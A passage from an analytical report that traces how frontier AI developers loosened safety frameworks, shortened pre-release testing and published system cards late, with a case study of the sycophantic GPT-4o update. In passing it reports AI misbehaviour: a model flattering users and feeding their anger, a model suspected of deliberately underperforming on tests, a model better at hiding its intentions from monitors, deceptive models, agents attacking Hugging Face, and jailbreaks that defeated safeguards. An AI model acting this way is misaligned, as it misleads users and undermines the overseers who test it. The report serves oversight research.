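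Structural secrecy might produce this kind of imbalance. A stricter safeguard is often someone's project, and that person will want it in the announcement, whereas an editor can weaken a safeguard by shortening a paragraph. Zhu acknowledges that changelog writers may simply be promoting the new measures, and makes no claim about intent.

### How far to trust the figures

A version of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45. Claude models also did all the later rechecks, and Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and acknowledges believing the hypothesis being tested. Using one developer's model to judge that developer and its rivals could bias the results, although the coding did not rate Anthropic's own revisions favorably.

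The coders agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced the change. Two more Claude models matched the final codes at about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale's inventor requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate is therefore the least dependable of the main results.

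Counting by section of the document, and checking only whether the developer announced some change in each one, lowers the strict rate to 49%. Nobody has measured the same thing for building codes or aircraft manuals, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Promises that lost their numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%, so developers were loosening standards that were already undemanding.

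xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed the company to having outside red-teamers test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give vetted red-teamers unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, which became "may notify".

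Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, a model would reach the threshold for speeding up AI research if it made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024 (for example, twice as fast). The September version dropped the example and the dates, and compares progress with "historical rates" instead. According to Zhu, Google announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The same revision replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also replaced a promise to update safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) with a statement that Google may update them if it considers this necessary.

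xAI later did something similar. In December 2025 its condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. By June 2026 it had replaced that figure with unspecified "acceptance criteria".

Vague thresholds pose a different problem from the one at NASA, where engineers kept changing a numerical limit and so left a record of how much damage they had accepted. If a threshold has no number, a developer can accept a higher result without appearing to exceed it. A developer may drop a number for innocent reasons, perhaps because it measured the wrong thing or implied more precision than the tests had, but it can state those reasons in its changelog.

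Stelling and colleagues caution that public wording may change while internal practice stays the same or improves, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. They argue that unless developers explain the changes, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening.

### Standards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework. A new clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system rated High or Critical risk without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. The changelog listed the clause, so Zhu codes it as an announced weakening.

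Other developers have similar provisions. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision lets the company consider how much a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Meta's thresholds apply only to harm that its model would "uniquely enable".

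Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weak is somewhat justified for misuse risks. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model has the weakest protections, so strict safeguards on another model prevent less harm. The reasoning is less justified for risks that come from the model itself. If a model might sabotage its developer's work, a rival's equally unsafe model doesn't justify weaker safeguards, because each model adds its own risk.

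These clauses also allow drift to spread between companies. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and nothing visibly goes wrong. A second may then relax its own safeguards, and a third can cite both as precedent. The industry now accepts more risk, though none of the companies has learned anything new about safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is true, and this disadvantage is a form of production pressure.

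### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known change concerns Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Its first framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to halt if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The September 2023 version committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build outran its ability to comply. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes the pledge as a promise to stop building the tools if Anthropic thought they had outstripped its ability to control them.

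Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this sentence with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if Anthropic could not immediately apply the ASL-3 safeguards that a model required. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. Zhu uses this change as a leading example of a silent weakening, because Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention it.

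The change was only partial. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, still required the company to pause training if a model reached the capabilities that called for ASL-3 security before that security was in place. In December 2025, METR still counted Anthropic among eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development.

Anthropic removed the unilateral promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also makes some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are taking the same precautions.

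The new rule shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to have its safeguards ready before it could continue, but now it has to delay only if there is clear evidence that it is ahead. Such evidence will seldom exist while several companies are at a similar level.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't establish that the risk is high. A laboratory trial it supported also produced ambiguous results. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus towards competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research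 institute, calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have dealt with this by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It says this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and that it preferred to change the promise openly before reaching those levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the underlying argument, which is about collective action. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

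Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and submits some of them to outside review. METR has published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report. Anthropic now provides more information than it used to, and METR can criticize that information in public, but a reviewer who finds the risk too high cannot make Anthropic stop.

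#### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Holden Karnofsky defends the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He works at Anthropic and helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that its text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later drop.

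The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from people relying on them. Employees, customers and legislators may have trusted the company partly because it said it would stop. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over METR's original proposal, which mentioned delaying development "if needed" so that protections would be ready in time. One reader thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying", but noted that the proposal also discussed the danger of only responsible companies holding back.

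METR warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises too gradually to prompt a response. A fixed threshold gives everyone a definite point at which to stop and argue. Version 3.0 relies more on written assessments of overall risk, and reviewers can judge the situation to be only slightly worse each time. Something similar happened with the O-rings, when reviewers repeatedly compared new damage with damage that an earlier review had accepted. The ambiguity that Anthropic describes weakens METR's warning somewhat, because a threshold doesn't make anyone stop if people can't agree that it has been crossed.

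NASA relaxed its standard for the O-rings after finding damage, whereas Anthropic relaxed its promise before the event that would have tested it, and published its reasons. Anthropic may have been admitting early that it could not keep its promise in a competitive race, or it may have been removing a constraint before it had to comply with it. Both interpretations fit the public record, but Anthropic's evidence was mainly a prediction about how rivals would behave and included no test result showing that continuing had become safer.

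The revised text became the next baseline, and Anthropic revised it four more times by July 2026. Zhu found five material changes in the first of these revisions, four of which weakened the framework.

### What the dates can tell

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether revisions follow safety findings or competitive events. Here are five major revisions, each with the safety evidence relevant to the changes described above and a rival's launch from the preceding weeks.

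| Revision | Safety evidence beforehand | A rival's recent launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | None cited for the new pause wording | OpenAI's o1-preview, 33 days earlier |
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | An OpenAI model came close to helping novices make known biological threats | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 days earlier |
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | None cited | OpenAI's GPT-5, 13 days earlier |
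| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | None cited for the vaguer research threshold | OpenAI's GPT-5, 46 days earlier |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Ambiguous biology tests and laboratory trial | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 19 days earlier |

The right-hand column shows that every revision came less than seven weeks after a rival's launch, but this is almost no evidence that the launches prompted the revisions, because the same pattern could easily arise by chance. If rivals launch one important model a month at random times, a randomly chosen date has about a 78% chance of falling within 46 days after a launch, and five such dates have about a 30% chance of all doing so. With two launches a month, the chance for all five rises to 79%.

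A developer's own launches may matter more, since that is when a strict rule constrains the developer most. OpenAI published its new framework one day before releasing its o3 model. But a company has good reason to settle its rules before a launch, so this timing is ambiguous too.

The middle column is more useful because it shows that developers cited no safety finding for three of the revisions. This doesn't prove drift, since a company may have had sound reasons that it didn't write down, but it leaves no public evidence that the developers changed their frameworks in those cases because of something they learned. OpenAI's finding pointed towards more caution, so it can't justify a clause that permits less. Anthropic's biology results were real and came before version 3.0. They help explain why the company wanted something other than sharp thresholds, but not why its promise to delay should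 depend on having a lead.

In two of the five cases, the wording is better evidence than the timing. OpenAI included a rival's conduct in the conditions for its safeguards, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause. Both companies present this as a judgement about safety, arguing that restraint by one company may achieve little or even backfire. The judgement may be correct, but it is a response to competitors, which is associated with drift under the test.

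### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require developers to explain their revisions, but developers can comply with a general description.

Long explanations can still leave many changes unannounced. In about 14,000 words on version 3.0, Anthropic argued openly for dropping the pause but, on the strict measure, left 58 of 86 material changes unannounced. One of these changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Developers that published more separate items in their accounts tended to leave less unannounced, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly.

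The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu examined one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted or only partly described two of them. Anthropic did not publicly state whether those two changes made the framework stricter or looser. Important edits can also be hard to spot in a redline among minor corrections to punctuation, so the proposal calls for a list of changes that gives the direction of each.

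Such a duty would also have to cover changes made without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited copy that had the same version number. The edit removed the words that had applied the framework to models that matched the frontier without exceeding it.

Listing every change to a safety framework would stop auditors from unknowingly treating each weakened commitment as the baseline, but it would not ensure that anyone objected. In August 1985, for example, NASA headquarters saw every known case of O-ring damage and let the shuttle keep flying.

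## How long models are tested before release, and when results are published

Safety frameworks list the dangers a developer must test for but rarely say how long the tests should take. In a 2024 list of its safety practices, OpenAI promised to test models before release, both internally and with outside experts, but it could keep that promise with six months of testing or with one week. A company that shortens its tests therefore breaks no written rule, and anyone who suspects that standards are slipping has to rely on dates and testimony.

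### From six months to one week

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI also used that time to retrain the model. OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

That July the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, they said that the safety team was pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that invitations to the launch party went out before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said.

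A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, gave the company's side. In the Sun Journal's version of the story, this person agreed that the tests took one week and called that sufficient, though "squeezed". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* adds that the person admitted this was not the best way to do it. The one-week figure is fairly well established because the critics and the company's representative both gave it, though they disagreed about whether a week was enough.

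The named witnesses provide less evidence about GPT-4o's testing. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had taken second place to products, but he gave no details of the model's tests. William Saunders, a former research engineer, complained that safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, so he was describing earlier products.

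Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. OpenAI says in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June, from about ten weeks before the launch until six weeks after it. People can therefore truthfully say that testing lasted months or a week, depending on which tests they count. The week matters more to the release decision because it covered the tests under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's rule was to deploy a model only if those tests, with safeguards in place, put its risk at "medium" or below.

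In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests had become normal at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says they sometimes had less than a week and quotes a current tester who called this reckless.

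The report draws on eight sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But all eight are anonymous, and their comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. The six months for GPT-4 included retraining, whereas the "days" may refer only to the final round of tests on a nearly finished model.

After GPT-4o, the preparedness team's representative said that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". If the Financial Times's sources were right, a testing schedule that OpenAI had conceded was poor became routine within a year. Of the steps in this history, this one looks most like normalization, but the evidence for it is almost entirely anonymous testimony.

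### Late and missing system cards

Publication dates are easier to establish than testing periods. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card with the model, but published GPT-4o's 87 days after release. Millions of people could therefore use GPT-4o before anyone outside OpenAI could read the test results in its system card.

Three more models were released without a model card in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, labelling it experimental, and published its card 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and published no card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it advertised as the world's most intelligent model, and published a card about six weeks later.

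OpenAI and Google had made voluntary commitments to the White House on independent testing and public transparency. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a model card, so a card published three weeks after release arguably complied with them. The explanations for the gaps also had some merit, since GPT-4.1 was less capable in several ways than models OpenAI had already documented, and an experimental release is a reasonable way to find faults. But developers decide which models to label "experimental" or "not a frontier model", and they can stretch those labels to cover the next release too.

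OpenAI published the cards for its flagship models GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and GPT-6.2 (November 2026) on the day of release, so late cards did not become its norm for flagship models. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but GPT-5.2's card came out before that. Exceptions continued below the flagship level. In early 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not Pro, which it sold for harder problems.

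OpenAI also began documenting some smaller releases as supplements to an existing system card, which makes the previous model an explicit baseline. In October 2026 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), hidden instructions and alignment, so OpenAI did not simply assume that Terra would behave like Astra.

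Results published on release day can contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected scores from a wrongly configured health test 19 days after release, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after release, it had added a warning to the alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning would have been more useful on the first day. Still, OpenAI dated and described these changes, which is more than developers did for many of the framework revisions that Zhu traced.

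### The dispute over GPT-5.5's safeguards

A card published on time is still the developer's own account, so it matters whether anyone else can check it. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, rated it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI offered a version to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

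AISI's experts had tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests, in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. It said its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that version, so it could not say whether the changes worked.

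Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, concedes that the new safeguards may well have been robust, and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. He objects that a company can release a model before an independent tester has confirmed that a fix works.

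The objection is sound, but OpenAI had more evidence than Mulloy, who relied on a plausible explanation when he waived the O-ring launch constraint in 1985. OpenAI had people attack the repaired safeguards, though it chose and paid for those campaigns and alone judged which jailbreaks counted as verified and severe. Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that OpenAI deliberately kept AISI from testing, but a technical problem a few days before launch also prevents testing if the company is unwilling to postpone the launch.

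By the next flagship, GPT-5.6, AISI was testing safeguards again. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. General release followed 13 days later, with a new card. This gave outsiders some experience of the model before the public had it, although OpenAI had not volunteered the delay.

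### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-documented testing period is for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models. SecureBio, an organization that assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology, tested the model and gave the dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. It gained access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions that were candidates for launch. It delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after gaining access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first had access.

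To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block requests that the model might answer. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with the biology classifiers disabled, which showed whether the model would refuse by itself. One test consisted of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

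After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request, and SecureBio reran the test to confirm the refusals. The public would probably not have noticed the fault, because every version blocked every request when the classifiers were on. The fault would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers or had special access without them.

SecureBio could verify this repair before release, whereas AISI could not verify the repair to GPT-5.5. The two cases show that releasing a model before the evaluator could check a repair, as happened in April, had not become standard practice everywhere by November. Because they involve different testers and different dangers, they don't prove that OpenAI now gives every evaluator time to check a repair. SecureBio's experience also suggests that a few days can be enough to find a serious fault when the tester has a benchmark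 ready and knows how earlier models scored on it.

Other questions took longer to settle, and may never have been settled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology where OpenAI's own tests had found little progress. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the testing firm Irregular measured no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized some tests and deliberately did worse on them. This is speculation, but OpenAI did report more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. If he is right, running the same tests for longer would not help much.

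The public also learned some results only after the release. About two weeks later, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to get in.

### A shorter cycle

| Release | Time for safety testing | System card | What outsiders could check |
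|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | With release | Experts tested early versions |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the framework's tests | 87 days after | Red-teamers had versions from early March |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | — | 22 days after | No card for three weeks |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | — | None | No card |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | — | About six weeks after | No card for six weeks |
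| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | — | April 2026 | AISI broke the safeguards but could not verify the repair |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 13-day limited preview before general release | With preview and general release | AISI tested the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | — | With release | AISI and Apollo Research tested alignment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 22 days from SecureBio's first access to release | With release | SecureBio verified a repair |

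The second column can't show a trend by itself because it mixes different kinds of period, such as a week of OpenAI's internal tests and three weeks of access for one outside group.

The intervals between releases are clearer. GPT-4o came 14 months after GPT-4. In 2026, GPT-5.6 came about eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later, and GPT-6.2 Astra came almost eleven weeks after that. OpenAI also released smaller models in between, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, an update to both in October, and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its rivals were releasing models as fast, and Mowshowitz lists new ones from Anthropic and Google in the same few weeks as GPT-6.2.

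A company can test one model while it sells another, so frequent releases don't prove that tests are hasty, but they do make long tests very hard to fit in. If OpenAI tested each flagship for six months, as it did GPT-4, then at the 2026 pace of releases it would have two newer models waiting by the time it released the first. The schedule rules out six months of testing without any manager having to decide that it is too careful, just as the shuttle's schedule ruled out thorough analysis between flights.

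As an outside tester, AISI faces the same problem. It spent five months building its hardest test, twice the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The case for shorter tests

Days may be the wrong measure of testing, because much of it is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take about three days on 10,000 such chips. A week in 2026 could therefore include far more testing than a month did in 2023.

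OpenAI also replays old conversations, replacing the original answers with a new model's, to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use. This is quick, and it covers the ordinary requests that red-teamers tend to neglect. But the method has a short track record, and OpenAI says in the same card that it had changed the procedure too much since GPT-5.5 to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. Automated tests also mostly check for failures that somebody has thought of, and the public has only OpenAI's figures for how much computing it used.

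Developers can also argue that a new model often differs little from the last one, so they need not start testing from scratch each time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those for the previous two models. Some outside results support the argument. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and their scores on one virology test differed by about three percentage points.

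Yet SecureBio found the drop in refusals, from 100% to 2.1%, in the same pair of models. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-5.6 failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in every run it finished. Because successive models are only sometimes alike, a developer can reasonably conclude that two models are similar only after a full set of tests, and can't use similarity to justify running fewer.

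The public record gives more support to the argument that testing starts before a model is finished. GPT-4o's red-teamers worked on early versions, and OpenAI says it built later tests around the weaknesses they found. The company went further with GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it began requiring new models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. This is the kind of tightening that should follow a safety incident. But later training can change the behavior that early testers saw, so somebody still has to check the version that is released.

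System cards have grown. The sections on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning take up about 17 pages in the GPT-5.6 card and about 51 in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published two months later. Mowshowitz had complained in *GPT-5.6* that the earlier card lacked the kind of alignment work he expected from Anthropic, and the later card expanded its coverage of that area. OpenAI used some of the space to report bad news, including that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its intentions from monitors.

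A longer card describes more of the tests a company ran, but it doesn't show whether testers had time to follow up a strange result. If every card listed when each evaluator gained access, when it received the final version and when managers approved the release, as SecureBio did for its own part, outsiders could see whether testing time was shrinking without relying on anonymous employees.

### Whether disclosure rose or fell

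Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers changed the criteria for the first time in 2025. They also added companies they had not assessed before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These changes can lower the average even if no company becomes more secretive. The 2024 average was also higher because developers, at the researchers' request, gave them previously unpublished information covering an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

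The index also covers much more than safety tests. The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, which they have commercial reasons to hide. A developer can therefore publish a longer system card and still score lower than before. The index suggests that overall openness declined up to the end of 2025, though by an uncertain amount. It is weak evidence about safety results, and it predates all the system cards published in 2026.

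## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the policy of learning from releases

Testing helps only if a developer acts on its testers' findings, and outsiders rarely learn how a company weighed those findings. One exception is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it gave users the answers they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, its responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

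OpenAI published two explanations of the mistake. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and covered the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

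### How the training went wrong

To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and trains the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

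The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the information ChatGPT stores about each user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

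OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but a made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

candid = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

flattering = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

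The candid answer wins until *w* reaches 37.5%, after which the flattering one wins. Three changes that each shift the balance by 15 points would all pass if tested separately, but together they would reverse the result.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update.

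None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for false statements, but it used those results mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

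When the update was released, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The model therefore departed from the company's own rule.

The A/B result was almost no evidence that the model met this standard. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them, so that answers look better without being better. If users are as likely to approve of a flattering model as of a good one, their approval doesn't change the odds that the model is sycophantic, and if they prefer flattery, it raises them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted such ratings in the A/B results, so the test was likely to repeat any error in the training.

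### Testers who could not give a number

The best warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these subjective reports alone, despite good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

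Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch faced a similar difficulty when NASA asked them to quantify a concern based on photographs and judgement. In both cases, decision-makers gave more weight to numbers that did not measure the danger than to observations that came closer to doing so. The Challenger warning was much stronger, though. Thiokol's engineers named the part they expected to fail and recommended against launching, whereas OpenAI's testers had a vague impression of a product that the company could withdraw.

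OpenAI would release very little if every vague impression could stop a launch, but it could have delayed this update for a few days while someone read through conversations to find out what was bothering the testers. Neither account mentions a deadline or a rival as a reason not to wait, although a company might not volunteer such a reason.

The success of earlier updates may have contributed by giving OpenAI false assurance, though OpenAI doesn't give this as a cause. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it didn't proactively announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle.

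OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to change how it approves models. Later releases provide some evidence about four of the five changes listed here.

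| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 system card, in August 2025, reported results of a sycophancy test |
| Let deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor alignment tests |
| Give more weight to testers' impressions | None that outsiders can easily see |
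| Sometimes let volunteers try a model early | GPT-5.6 had a limited preview, but for selected partners and at the US government's request |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI published an addendum for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra |

The cancellation is the strongest evidence that OpenAI learned from the episode. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the cancelled model showed higher levels of deception. OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress in early 2025, but in 2026 such results contributed to the cancellation of a flagship model.

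OpenAI had also made a harder promise, to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the measurements looked good. The cancellation doesn't show whether it would keep this promise, because the test results were bad. Outsiders could confirm that it had only if OpenAI held back a model that had passed its tests and explained why.

The update itself does not appear to be a case of normalization. OpenAI restored the earlier model, admitted the error and promised stricter checks, so the departure did not become the baseline for the next release decision. NASA took no comparable steps on the O-rings before 1986.

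### The case for learning from releases

As a second lesson from the episode, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in steps and correcting the faults that appear in use.

OpenAI had set out its case for the policy in a March 2025 statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. In that case, developers could learn little from existing systems about the one that mattered, and could only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it held back in 2019 for fear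 of misuse.

OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the next, developers can use what they learn from the current one to make the next one safe. Releases also give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

The argument depends on successive systems being alike in the ways that matter for safety. But a dangerous ability may appear suddenly between one release and the next, even if general usefulness grows smoothly. Hacking ability jumped in this way between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so experience with GPT-5.6 would have been a poor guide to its successor.

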